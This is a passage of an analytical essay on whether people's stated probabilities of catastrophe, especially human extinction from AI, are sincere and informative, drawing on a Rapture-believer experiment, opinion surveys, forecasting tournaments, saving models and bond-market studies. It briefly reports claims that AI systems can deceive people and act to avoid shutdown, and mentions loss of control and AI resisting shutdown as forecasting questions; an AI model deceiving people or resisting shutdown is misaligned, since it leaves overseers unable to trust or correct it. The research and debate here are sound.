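These choices imply that the followers put the chance of the Rapture at 98.6% or more. The Adventists' answers suggest that $7 in four weeks is worth about the same as $5 now, so each later dollar is worth 5/7 of a dollar today. If a follower thinks the world has a chance *p* of carrying on as normal, $500 after the date is worth 500 × 5/7 × *p* today. For this to be no better than $5, *p* can be at most 1.4%. This fits the survey, in which most of the followers said they were certain.

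The comparison group makes other explanations less likely. If people had misunderstood the task or doubted that the researchers would pay in June, the Adventists should have taken the $5 too. Followers could still have trusted the researchers less than the Adventists did, but that would hardly explain why nearly all of them refused $500.

Wanting to look faithful is also an unlikely reason, since the choices were private. A follower might have refused the later money out of loyalty to God, without really expecting the world to end. The researchers' own model allows for something similar, because people in it who think that only complete faith earns salvation may choose to believe completely and then act on that belief. Having to give up more money should then discourage those who are close to doubting. Someone who would have waited for any amount above $5 stood to receive about $79 on average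 if the choice counted. By insisting on $5, a follower gave up about $37 on average in the group with a 50% chance that the choice counted and less than $5 in the group with a 6% chance, yet followers in both groups chose alike.

The study included only 23 followers, so the researchers could easily have missed a few who had doubts. They were not allowed to offer sums large enough to put pressure on people, so they could not test whether $5,000 or $500,000 would have made a difference. About half of the people who read the consent form declined. Some objected that the task resembled gambling or counted as work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers were probably among those who declined.

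When May 21 passed, followers revised the prediction rather than saying they had never believed it. The researchers read 1,538 posts on an online forum from the month before and the month after. Within hours, members were suggesting that the Rapture would follow Jerusalem time, and then that someone had forgotten to account for daylight saving. They kept moving the date by a day or less until Camping announced on May 23 that a "spiritual" judgment had taken place.

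The experiment shows that people can sincerely hold an extreme belief about the end of the world, but it can test only beliefs about the near future. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the world will end within four weeks needs only $7.07 instead of $7.00 to make waiting worthwhile. On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day coming in their lifetime at about 40%. Spread evenly over forty years, that is about 0.1% for any four weeks. Their ordinary-looking choices are therefore what we should expect if they sincerely held that belief.

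### The many who expect the end

Camping's followers were a tiny minority, but many more people say that the end is coming. Billet, Shariff and colleagues (2026) found that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans believed that the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. That figure is the share of people who hold the belief, not the probability that Americans assign to it. "The end of the world" also covers much more than human extinction, including a divine judgment that some believers look forward to.

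The researchers measured five aspects of these beliefs: how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence a person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They developed the measure in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, according to the preprint, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw more danger in threats such as war, climate change and new technology, and were more willing to support extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention.

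This fits with Fiske's findings on nuclear war, since people again differed in whether they thought anyone could stop the catastrophe. A poll that asked only whether the world will end soon would combine the two groups, although they want opposite things. But telling a researcher that you support extreme action is as easy as saying that the world is ending, so people could give both answers to express the same general alarm.

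The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that most people who say the world will end soon believe it. His *Dreaming of the End of the World* cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and 8% named December 2012, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Very few of them seem to have taken out big loans they would never have to repay, or visited their families one last time. Levy concludes that they were absorbed in a kind of make-believe, like viewers of a television series about ancient aliens who may even say they believe it. He suspects that some people who talk about the chance of doom from AI are enjoying the story in the same way, though he thinks it is too early to judge the experts who talk about it.

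Levy's argument is strongest for the 8% who named the Mayan date, which was seven months away. Someone who was sure of it would have had good reason to change their plans. But Levy offers no data on what these people did, and the poll did not record how confident they were. Someone who gave that date a 10% chance of being right would have been foolish to take out a loan that she would probably have to repay.

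The argument is much weaker for people who expect the world to end at some point in their lifetime. Like the Adventists, they still have good reason to go to work, pay their bills and save for old age, in case they are wrong or the end comes late. If they also believe that God will decide the matter, or that nobody can stop it, they have even less reason to act.

Levy also points out that there are only a few, mostly anecdotal, reports of people abandoning their businesses even among the Millerites, an American movement that expected Judgment Day in the 1840s. Augenblick and colleagues cite a historian's account that Millerites were reportedly willing to make very costly financial decisions as the date approached. Both accounts rest on stories about the movement, but in 2011 researchers could watch believers choose, and almost all of them gave up the chance of $500 for $5. Camping's followers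 had sought out a Bible class taught by the prophet, whereas the people in the Ipsos poll had only answered a question. A similar offer to the 8% in November 2012 would have shown how many of them were believers too.

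## Deciding whether the evidence carries over to extinction from AI

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated from 2,407 answers that the median for all US adults was 15% and the mean 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% of people said exactly 0. These figures are now out of date, because AI and the public debate about it have changed greatly in the three years since.

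People had sounded less alarmed two months earlier, when Rethink Priorities asked a similar sample to answer in words. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought so for within fifty. Most people chose "not at all likely" or "slightly likely". The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament, and their median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was only 2%.

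Newer public surveys that ask for a probability tend not to ask about extinction alone. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that used a likelihood scale from 0 to 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares the public with AI experts and with *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience of a talk at Harvard.

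| Survey | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Significant harm to humanity if advanced AI is built without proper safeguards | Half thought it very likely |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median of 50% before the talk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 35% |

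None of these can replace the 15% from 2023, because two are about a much wider class of harm and the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. A Politico poll from September 2026 did ask about the destruction of humanity, but its answers were in words such as "moderate", which nobody can convert into a percentage with any confidence. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance of it, 17% were "almost certain", and 22% thought the risk very small or nil.

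### What one talk changed

The speaker at Harvard was Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then the physics teacher Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Their median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

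That jump exaggerates the change. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Those who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
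|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

They may have learned something, but the table can't distinguish learning from persuasion or from weakly held first answers. Someone who hears a good argument for the first time should change their mind more than someone who has read it many times. But a skilled speaker with a bad argument would also have most success with newcomers, and any speaker would have more success with people whose first answer was little more than a guess.

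Other details help a little. If people had simply picked a new number each time, about as many should have moved down as up, so the talk itself must have made a difference. Some of that may have been politeness or social pressure, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They also found that people became more confident in their answers, and take this as a sign that beliefs really changed. However, successful persuasion makes people more confident too, whether or not the argument is sound. (Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.)

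People's views of their own lifespan were much harder to change. Official survival figures hardly changed the answers of HRS respondents, who had decades of evidence about their own health. Few people have comparable evidence about AI to weigh against an hour of argument.

### Six conditions

The economic surveys suggest six conditions that help lay answers to be informative, or help researchers to find out whether they are. Extinction from AI meets few of them:

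| Condition | Own survival or job loss | National inflation | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Yes | Hardly any | No |
| Repeated experience and feedback | Some, mostly from other people's cases | Yes | No |
| A known frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| A personal stake | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few decisions depend on it |
| Little party colouring | Yes | No | Partly |
| An outcome researchers can observe | Yes | Yes | No |

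Not every condition is necessary. In an experiment, people acted on their inflation forecasts even though they had almost no private information and party loyalty influences such forecasts. Workers also ranked their risks of dismissal correctly while overestimating the average risk about fivefold, so they can't have been relying on the known frequency. But forecasts of extinction from AI meet fewer of the conditions than the inflation forecasts, which lacked two and tended to follow recent prices and party loyalty.

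### What respondents can know

Extinction would happen to everyone, so nobody has private information about their own risk, but people can still differ in how much they know about AI.

Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of AI with questions about what it can already do. Among people with high scores, 79% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65% of those with moderate scores and 48% of those with low scores. These differences may not show that knowledge makes people take the danger more seriously, because the test gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Both answers are correct, but someone afraid of AI would be likely to guess them. People who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge had views closer to those of the low scorers, so the link between knowledge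 and worry depends on how researchers measure knowledge.

People also can't draw on experience when they estimate the chance of extinction from AI. Shoppers can compare last year's guess about inflation with this year's prices, and most people in their fifties have watched relatives grow old. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write that feedback on the accuracy of forecasts about catastrophes on this scale is slow, and that good substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They had professional forecasters in mind, and the public gets even less practice at forecasting.

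Many people have barely considered the question. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 study, asked 395 Americans for the chance of human extinction from any cause, and 49 of them commented, unprompted, that they rarely or never thought about it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name three likely causes of extinction within a century. AI was mentioned by 9%, compared with about 17% who picked it from a list in an earlier YouGov poll.

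Awareness has grown since. The Existential Risk Observatory has put a similar open question to samples of about 300 Americans, and the share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, then 15%, and most recently 24%. The group also asked for probabilities and noticed that many people "would just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as a threat to human existence. The group campaigns for the public to take such risks seriously, so it had no reason to play down high answers.

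Yet people don't always feel they are guessing. In the 2018 study, the typical respondent rated their confidence in their 100-year estimate at 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the most common rating was 100. Someone who writes 1% and reports complete confidence may be sure only that extinction is very unlikely.

Knowing how often an event happens would help a survey respondent estimate its probability. Job losses, deaths and price rises have published rates, but AI has never wiped out a species, and systems capable of it would be new. Humanity's long survival is some evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but very little about the risk from a technology that didn't exist. Without a known rate, answers can vary widely. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* cites two surveys by Spencer Greenberg that used identical wording and had more than 200 respondents each. The median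 estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference.

### Relying on experts who disagree

Most people who form a view on extinction from AI have to rely on what others tell them. This isn't irrational, since patients also rely on doctors when judging how long they will live. But doctors can check their forecasts against deaths, and they usually agree with each other more closely than AI experts do.

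Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how expert estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction. Readers could easily take all three as estimates of the same event.

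Other experts give figures a hundred times lower. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A reader who trusts both groups equally could average the two probabilities, which gives about 10%, or average on a scale of ratios (the geometric mean of the odds), which gives about 1.7%. Both methods are standard, so even a reader who has all the figures and no emotions about them can reasonably arrive at either answer.

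She also can't expect the experts to settle the question soon. In the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*) gave specialists and superforecasters four months to exchange arguments and rewarded them for sharing their best ones. Neither group changed the other's views much.

People also distrust the AI company leaders who warn of the danger. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, although 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll, 26% thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. So people can accept a warning without much trusting the person who gives it, perhaps because a company head seems to be speaking against his own interest when he calls his product dangerous.

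Someone who says 15% because Hinton said 10 to 20% can sincerely believe that number, but her answer adds no evidence about the risk. If 2,000 people all took their figure from Hinton, a poll of them would only repeat his opinion, and averaging their answers would not remove any error in it, however large the survey.

### Stake and party

Having a stake in an outcome helps people estimate its probability well mainly when they have used the estimate to make a decision, such as whether to look for another job. Respondents have the largest possible stake in extinction, because they would die too, but hardly anyone needs to work out whether the chance is 2% or 20% to make a decision.

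In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of Americans said they worried only a little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. Respondents who thought extinction more likely were more in favour of a pause in some AI research. In the 2018 study, people who gave higher chances of extinction wanted the government to give the risk more priority, but the correlation was only about 0.18. Both correlations are between survey answers, so general alarm could explain them.

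Party loyalty seems to affect these answers less than it affects inflation forecasts, though the evidence is mixed. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Equal shares of the two groups were almost certain that it would. They differed more on whether AI had advanced far enough to justify a pause, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreeing that it had.

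The trend is less reassuring. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The White House changed party in between, and a Republican president friendly to the industry may have made AI look more threatening to liberals. But when party loyalty drives economic forecasts, the two sides usually move in opposite directions after an election, and here conservatives hardly moved. AI also became far more capable over those years, so liberals may have been responding to events that conservatives read differently or paid less attention to.

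Trust in the people giving the warnings may be part of the reason. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Two people can therefore give different answers because they trust different people, even if neither is answering out of political loyalty.

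Clearer Thinking, however, found no significant effect of political alignment on Americans' overall concern about AI, a measure that covered many worries besides extinction. All of these findings also share an ambiguity that Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023. A person who says she is "concerned" that AI might end humanity may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that she feels anxious about it. The 61% could have risen without any liberal thinking extinction more likely.

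### An outcome nobody can record

Follow-up surveys cannot show whether people's stated probabilities of extinction were accurate, however long researchers wait. If anyone is left to interview, extinction has not happened, so the surveys can record only that outcome.

The squared penalty that Manski describes wouldn't work for scoring answers about extinction, because researchers could only ever record a penalty if extinction didn't happen. For an answer of *r*, that penalty is *r*², which is smallest when *r* is zero, whatever the true chance was.

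Suppose the true chance of extinction is 20%. Someone who says 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 expected for someone who says 0. But a follow-up can take place only if people survive, and in that case the person who said 20% has a penalty of 0.04 and the person who said 0 has none. If a hundred planets had the same risk and ran the same survey, researchers on about 80 of them would look up the old answers in 2101 and find that the people who ruled out extinction did best. The other 20 would have no researchers, so no published study on any planet would show that the people who gave high answers had been right to worry.

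Researchers can't test discrimination either, since there would never be both victims and survivors to compare.

Forecasts of disasters less severe than extinction can be tested, though slowly, because survivors could check what happened. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. People would also survive permanent disempowerment, which the Harvard question combined with extinction. They could remember their forecasts but might be unable to run surveys.

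### Accuracy on AI questions that resolve

If researchers can't check forecasts of extinction, they could find people who predict AI well over the next few years and give more weight to their long-run forecasts. The 2022 tournament made this possible. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any long-run risk.

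This is weaker evidence than it sounds against the idea that good forecasters can judge long-run risks. The 38 questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and only some were about AI. Participants were also a select group with similar levels of skill. The most and least accurate types of participant differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so a correlation would be hard to detect. But the result does mean that no one can yet use this record to choose between a forecaster who says 20% and one who says 0.12%.

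On AI alone, the specialists forecast better than the superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists, who were more worried about AI, underestimated it less.

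The public did much worse. A sample of college graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical graduate at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. If extinction estimates should be weighted by near-term accuracy, the public's deserve very little weight. But accuracy was not neatly related to how worried the three groups were. The graduates' median probability of extinction from AI was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%, although the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

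The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts about AI itself. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the public, experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert would take. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still running, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, which was already above the public's median forecast for December.

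On that question the public was only slightly behind the experts, but the gap grew when people looked further ahead. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate, superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Although expecting slower progress could be a reason to worry less about extinction, the public's median for extinction in 2023 was 15%, while a survey of AI researchers that year had a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The samples and questions differ, but the public's estimates of the danger don't seem to follow from its forecasts of the technology.

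There is a deeper problem with the substitute. A chance of extinction from AI is roughly the product of three others: that someone builds AI powerful enough, that people then lose control of it, and that everyone dies as a result. Take two people who agree on the first:

| | Powerful AI by 2100 | Loss of control, given powerful AI | Everyone dies, given loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
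| Concerned | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Sceptical | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.18% |

Questions about maths contests and software tasks test only the first column. These two people could make the same forecasts of AI progress for the next twenty years and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of more than 100.

Researchers could choose more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters to find events that would change their minds about the risk, and produced 75 forecasting questions. They then estimated how informative each answer would be about extinction by 2100. Questions chosen this way, such as whether AI systems will resist shutdown outside a laboratory, can reach the second column but hardly the third.

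Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from the general public, economists and AI specialists, so researchers will be able to check more of the public's forecasts about AI in the coming years. But skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether it does, for forecasts of any kind.

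### One ability or many

Someone could argue that the economic surveys show a general ability to turn beliefs into numbers. Respondents lower their survival estimates after a cancer diagnosis, raise their job-loss estimates when their firms are in trouble, and change their investments when their inflation forecasts change. The same kind of people answer questions about AI, and it would be odd if they lost this ability when the subject changed. Camping's followers had no experience of the end of the world, but their choices still matched what they said about it.

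Some features of the extinction answers support this. People give higher chances over longer periods, as they should. In the 2018 study the median for extinction from any cause was 5% over 100 years and 20% over 500. At a constant risk, 5% per century would add up to about 23% over five centuries, so the two medians fit together well. (The same people answered both questions, which may have helped them to be consistent.)

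Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding what they thought. In April 2023, it asked respondents what percentage of Americans they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, and the actual share in the survey was 9%. The two figures might have been much further apart if many people had exaggerated their fears to make a point or concealed them to avoid looking foolish.

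The public gave a lower probability than experts for one frightening AI outcome, a disaster that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The public said 35%, experts 62% and superforecasters 70%. If alarm alone explained the public's answers, its figure should have been the highest.

A critic can accept all of this and reply that a stated probability is only as good as what the person knows. In the economic surveys, the validity of answers differed greatly between topics, and even between groups answering the same question. Answers about survival were nearly useless among the least educated women, investors' crash forecasts rose after nearby earthquakes, and forecasts of national unemployment swung with elections. So being able to report a belief doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Manski himself claimed only that people answer sensibly about well-defined events that matter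 in their own lives.

The best evidence for this position is the effect of the response format. People who report a belief accurately should give roughly the same answer on two different scales. A finer scale didn't change people's estimates of the chance of catching a cold, but switching from percentages to odds and adding examples of rare events cut the median estimate for extinction by a factor of 750,000.

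The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a general ability to report beliefs would explain why people answer sincerely, while accuracy comes from knowing the topic. People's record of predicting job loss is good reason to trust that a respondent really holds the belief she reports about extinction, but it is no reason to think 15% is more accurate than 1 in 15 million.

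## Working out what a sincere extinction estimate should change

Nobody can check answers about extinction against outcomes, so the remaining test is whether people act on them. The most useful actions to study are private choices that require people to give something up, such as how much to save, whether to borrow and how long to stay in school. Support for a pause in AI research is a poor substitute, because people can express it without giving anything up.

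The test is fair only if researchers first work out how much a sincere person would change their behaviour. Economists have a standard way to do this, and for most survey answers it predicts very little change.

### Spending now or later

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a dollar this year or save it for next year. Four things matter:

- *r* is the interest rate after inflation, which is what she gains by waiting.
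- *ρ* is her impatience, meaning how much she prefers to have things sooner.
- *λ* is the yearly extinction *hazard*, the chance that humanity dies out in a given year if it has survived until then.
- *γ* is her dislike of uneven consumption. If *γ* is 2, spending 1% more makes one more dollar about 2% less valuable to her.

If she saves the dollar, it grows by *r*. It also loses value to her, by *ρ* because she would rather have it now and by *λ* because she may not be alive to spend it. If she plans to spend more next year anyway, it loses a further *γ* times the growth in her consumption, because she will need it less. Her plan is the best available when the gain equals the losses:

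*r* = *ρ* + *λ* + *γ* × (growth in consumption)

Rearranging gives the prediction:

growth in consumption = (*r* − *ρ* − *λ*)/*γ*

A higher hazard therefore leads her to shift some spending from the future to the present, so her consumption grows more slowly. The more she dislikes uneven consumption, the less spending she shifts.

To use a survey answer, we have to convert it into a yearly hazard. If the hazard *λ* is constant, humanity survives 74 years with probability *e*^(−74*λ*). A 15% chance of extinction by 2100 means this probability is 0.85, so *λ* is 0.22% a year. With *γ* = 2, that hazard lowers her consumption growth by 0.11 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.89% a year if the interest rate is 3% and impatience is 1%. A 0.22-point rise in the interest rate would cancel the effect.

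A 50% chance of extinction within ten years means a hazard of 6.9% a year, which lowers consumption growth by about 3.5 percentage points. Her spending would start much higher and then shrink by about 2.5% a year.

Even she should borrow only if the interest rate is low enough. If a credit card charged 20% after inflation, the formula would have her spending grow by (20 − 1 − 6.9)/2, or about 6% a year. She would do better to pay off the card and spend more later, even though she thinks she may well not live to do so. Her belief therefore doesn't justify the huge debts that a sceptic might expect her to have.

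### Finding the effect in a survey

Researchers would see the effect more easily in how much people save today. Spending that grows slightly more slowly over many years starts from a noticeably higher level, so the saving rate changes by more than the growth rate does.

Suppose a woman will earn the same income for forty years, has no savings yet and plans to have spent everything by the end. With the same interest rate and impatience as before, she saves about 15% of her income in the first year if she sees no risk of extinction. The table shows how much less she would save with different beliefs about that risk, including the most common answer (1%), the median (15%) and the mean (26%) from the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey. In the last row, the danger ends after ten years.

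| Chance of extinction | Yearly hazard | Fall in consumption growth | Fall in saving rate today | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% by 2100 | 0.014% | 0.007 points | 0.1 points | 627,000 |
| 15% by 2100 | 0.22% | 0.11 points | 1.6 points | 2,400 |
| 26% by 2100 | 0.41% | 0.20 points | 3 points | 700 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.9% | 3.5 points | 28 points | about 10 |

The last column gives the number of people a study would need in each of two groups, those with the belief and those who see no risk, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in their saving rates at the 5% significance level. That number is about 15.7 × (20/difference)², assuming that saving rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The effect sizes are illustrative. Someone with only fifteen years to plan for would change her saving much less, and incomes are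 rarely this steady.

Half of the Americans surveyed put the chance of extinction at 15% or less. A woman who sincerely believed 15% would save about $138 of every $1,000 she earned instead of $154. Most lay estimates, if sincere, should therefore lead to almost no visible change in behaviour. Only people who think extinction is both likely and near should behave noticeably differently.

A sample of 2,400 per group may be too small, because stated probabilities probably exaggerate the differences in what people believe. Australian workers' answers exaggerated the differences in their risk of losing a job by a factor of about six to ten. If people who say 15% for extinction believe something nearer 1.5%, their saving rate would fall by only about 0.16 percentage points, and a study would need about 240,000 people per group, compared with about 1,300 in the New York Fed's whole panel.

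Impatience also makes the link between extinction estimates and saving hard to test. It has the same effect in the formula as the extinction hazard, so a person who is 0.22 points more impatient saves as little as one who believes in a 15% chance of extinction. Impatience is also very hard to measure. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while economists usually assume about 5% in models of the whole economy. If people who worry about extinction are even slightly less patient than others, a survey will find the predicted link whether or not they mean their answers. The studies of nuclear fear and saving in the 1980s had the same weakness.

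### Do people adjust to a shorter life?

The prediction also assumes that people save and study less when they expect to die sooner. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, collected evidence on this from large changes in life expectancy:

- When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education.
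- In another study from Malawi, researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their survival how long they could expect to live. They then invested more in farming and livestock.
- People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- As fewer women died in childbirth in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy went with 3% more years of schooling.

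These are better tests than most surveys of saving, because something outside people's control changed their prospects or their beliefs. They show that people can act on a belief about how long they will live.

Schooling may be a more sensitive test than saving. For a 20-year-old who would otherwise live another sixty years, a hazard of 0.22% a year takes away about four years of expected life. If she responded as strongly as girls in Sri Lanka did, she would get about a tenth less schooling. The comparison is very rough, because the girls in Sri Lanka were responding to the risk of death in childbirth, which strikes young women, while most of the years lost to a small constant hazard come late in life. A student who expects AI to take over office work also has a reason to skip college that is unrelated to extinction.

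### Looking for the belief in interest rates

Chow and colleagues were mainly interested in what investors in financial markets expect. If savers thought AI might kill everyone, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. The same would happen if savers expected AI to make them rich, because they would have little need to save now.

The woman in the example can spend more today by saving less or borrowing, but the people of a country can't all do this at once, because the extra goods they would buy don't exist yet. In the simplest case, the country's consumption stays the same and the interest rate rises by the full amount of the hazard, at which point people no longer want to consume more than is available. If everyone shared the same fear, researchers would find it in interest rates, not in saving.

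The economists prefer interest rates to share prices because interest rates should rise whether people expect extinction or rapid growth, while share prices would respond differently to each. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise profits but also the interest rates that investors use to value those profits. Chow and colleagues confirmed part of this by comparing countries over time and finding that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates (rates after inflation).

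Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a blog post in January 2023, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI would not transform the world for decades or markets were badly wrong. Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026. That was the highest in at least twenty years, but within the normal historical range.

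This is good evidence that investors as a group did not expect extinction within a decade with 50% probability, since real rates would then have been about 7 points higher. It is almost no evidence about a 15% chance by 2100, which would add only 0.22 points. To see how little rates can reveal about a small hazard, suppose that impatience is 1% and people expect consumption to grow by 1% a year:

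- If *γ* is 1, the interest rate should be 2% without any risk of extinction. Treating the remaining 0.75 points as an extinction hazard would imply a 43% chance of extinction by 2100.
- If *γ* is 2, the interest rate should be 3%, which is already more than 2.75%. There is nothing left for extinction to explain.

Economists don't agree on whether *γ* is 1 or 2, so we can't infer from the level of interest rates whether investors fear a small yearly risk. We can infer even less about the public, whose savings have only a small influence on the bond market.

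### What happens to rates when AI improves

Measuring how interest rates move when news about AI arrives avoids some of these problems. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates (*yields*) on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple theory, better AI should have raised them. The falls were largest around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner.

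With *γ* = 2, the average fall would mean that investors had lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points, or had lowered the yearly chance of an "extreme" outcome by twice that, 0.098 points, as in the formula for saving. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. Over all 30 releases, the second reading would mean that the yearly chance had dropped by nearly 3 points. It is hard to see why investors would find such outcomes less likely each time AI got better.

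Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether the prospect of extinction or limitless wealth could fully explain the changes in bond prices. Either outcome would make two bonds that mature on the same day equally useless to their owners, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative prices. But ordinary long-term bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too.

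In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) reached a similar result with estimates of the *natural rate*, the real interest rate that should prevail once temporary shocks have passed. The natural rate has risen by about 1 percentage point in the United States since 2020, but their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI news. The unexplained rise is more than four times as large as the effect there would be if everyone believed in a 15% chance of extinction by 2100.

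### Other hopes and fears about AI

Someone who fears extinction usually expects AI to have other effects too, most obviously on wealth, and those expectations also affect saving. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column from January, Schrager (2026) describes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will create so much abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. A person who has stopped saving may therefore expect either extinction or wealth.

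Faster growth may not lower saving or raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In its scenario, AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth to owners of risky assets, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to become poorer and so want to save more.

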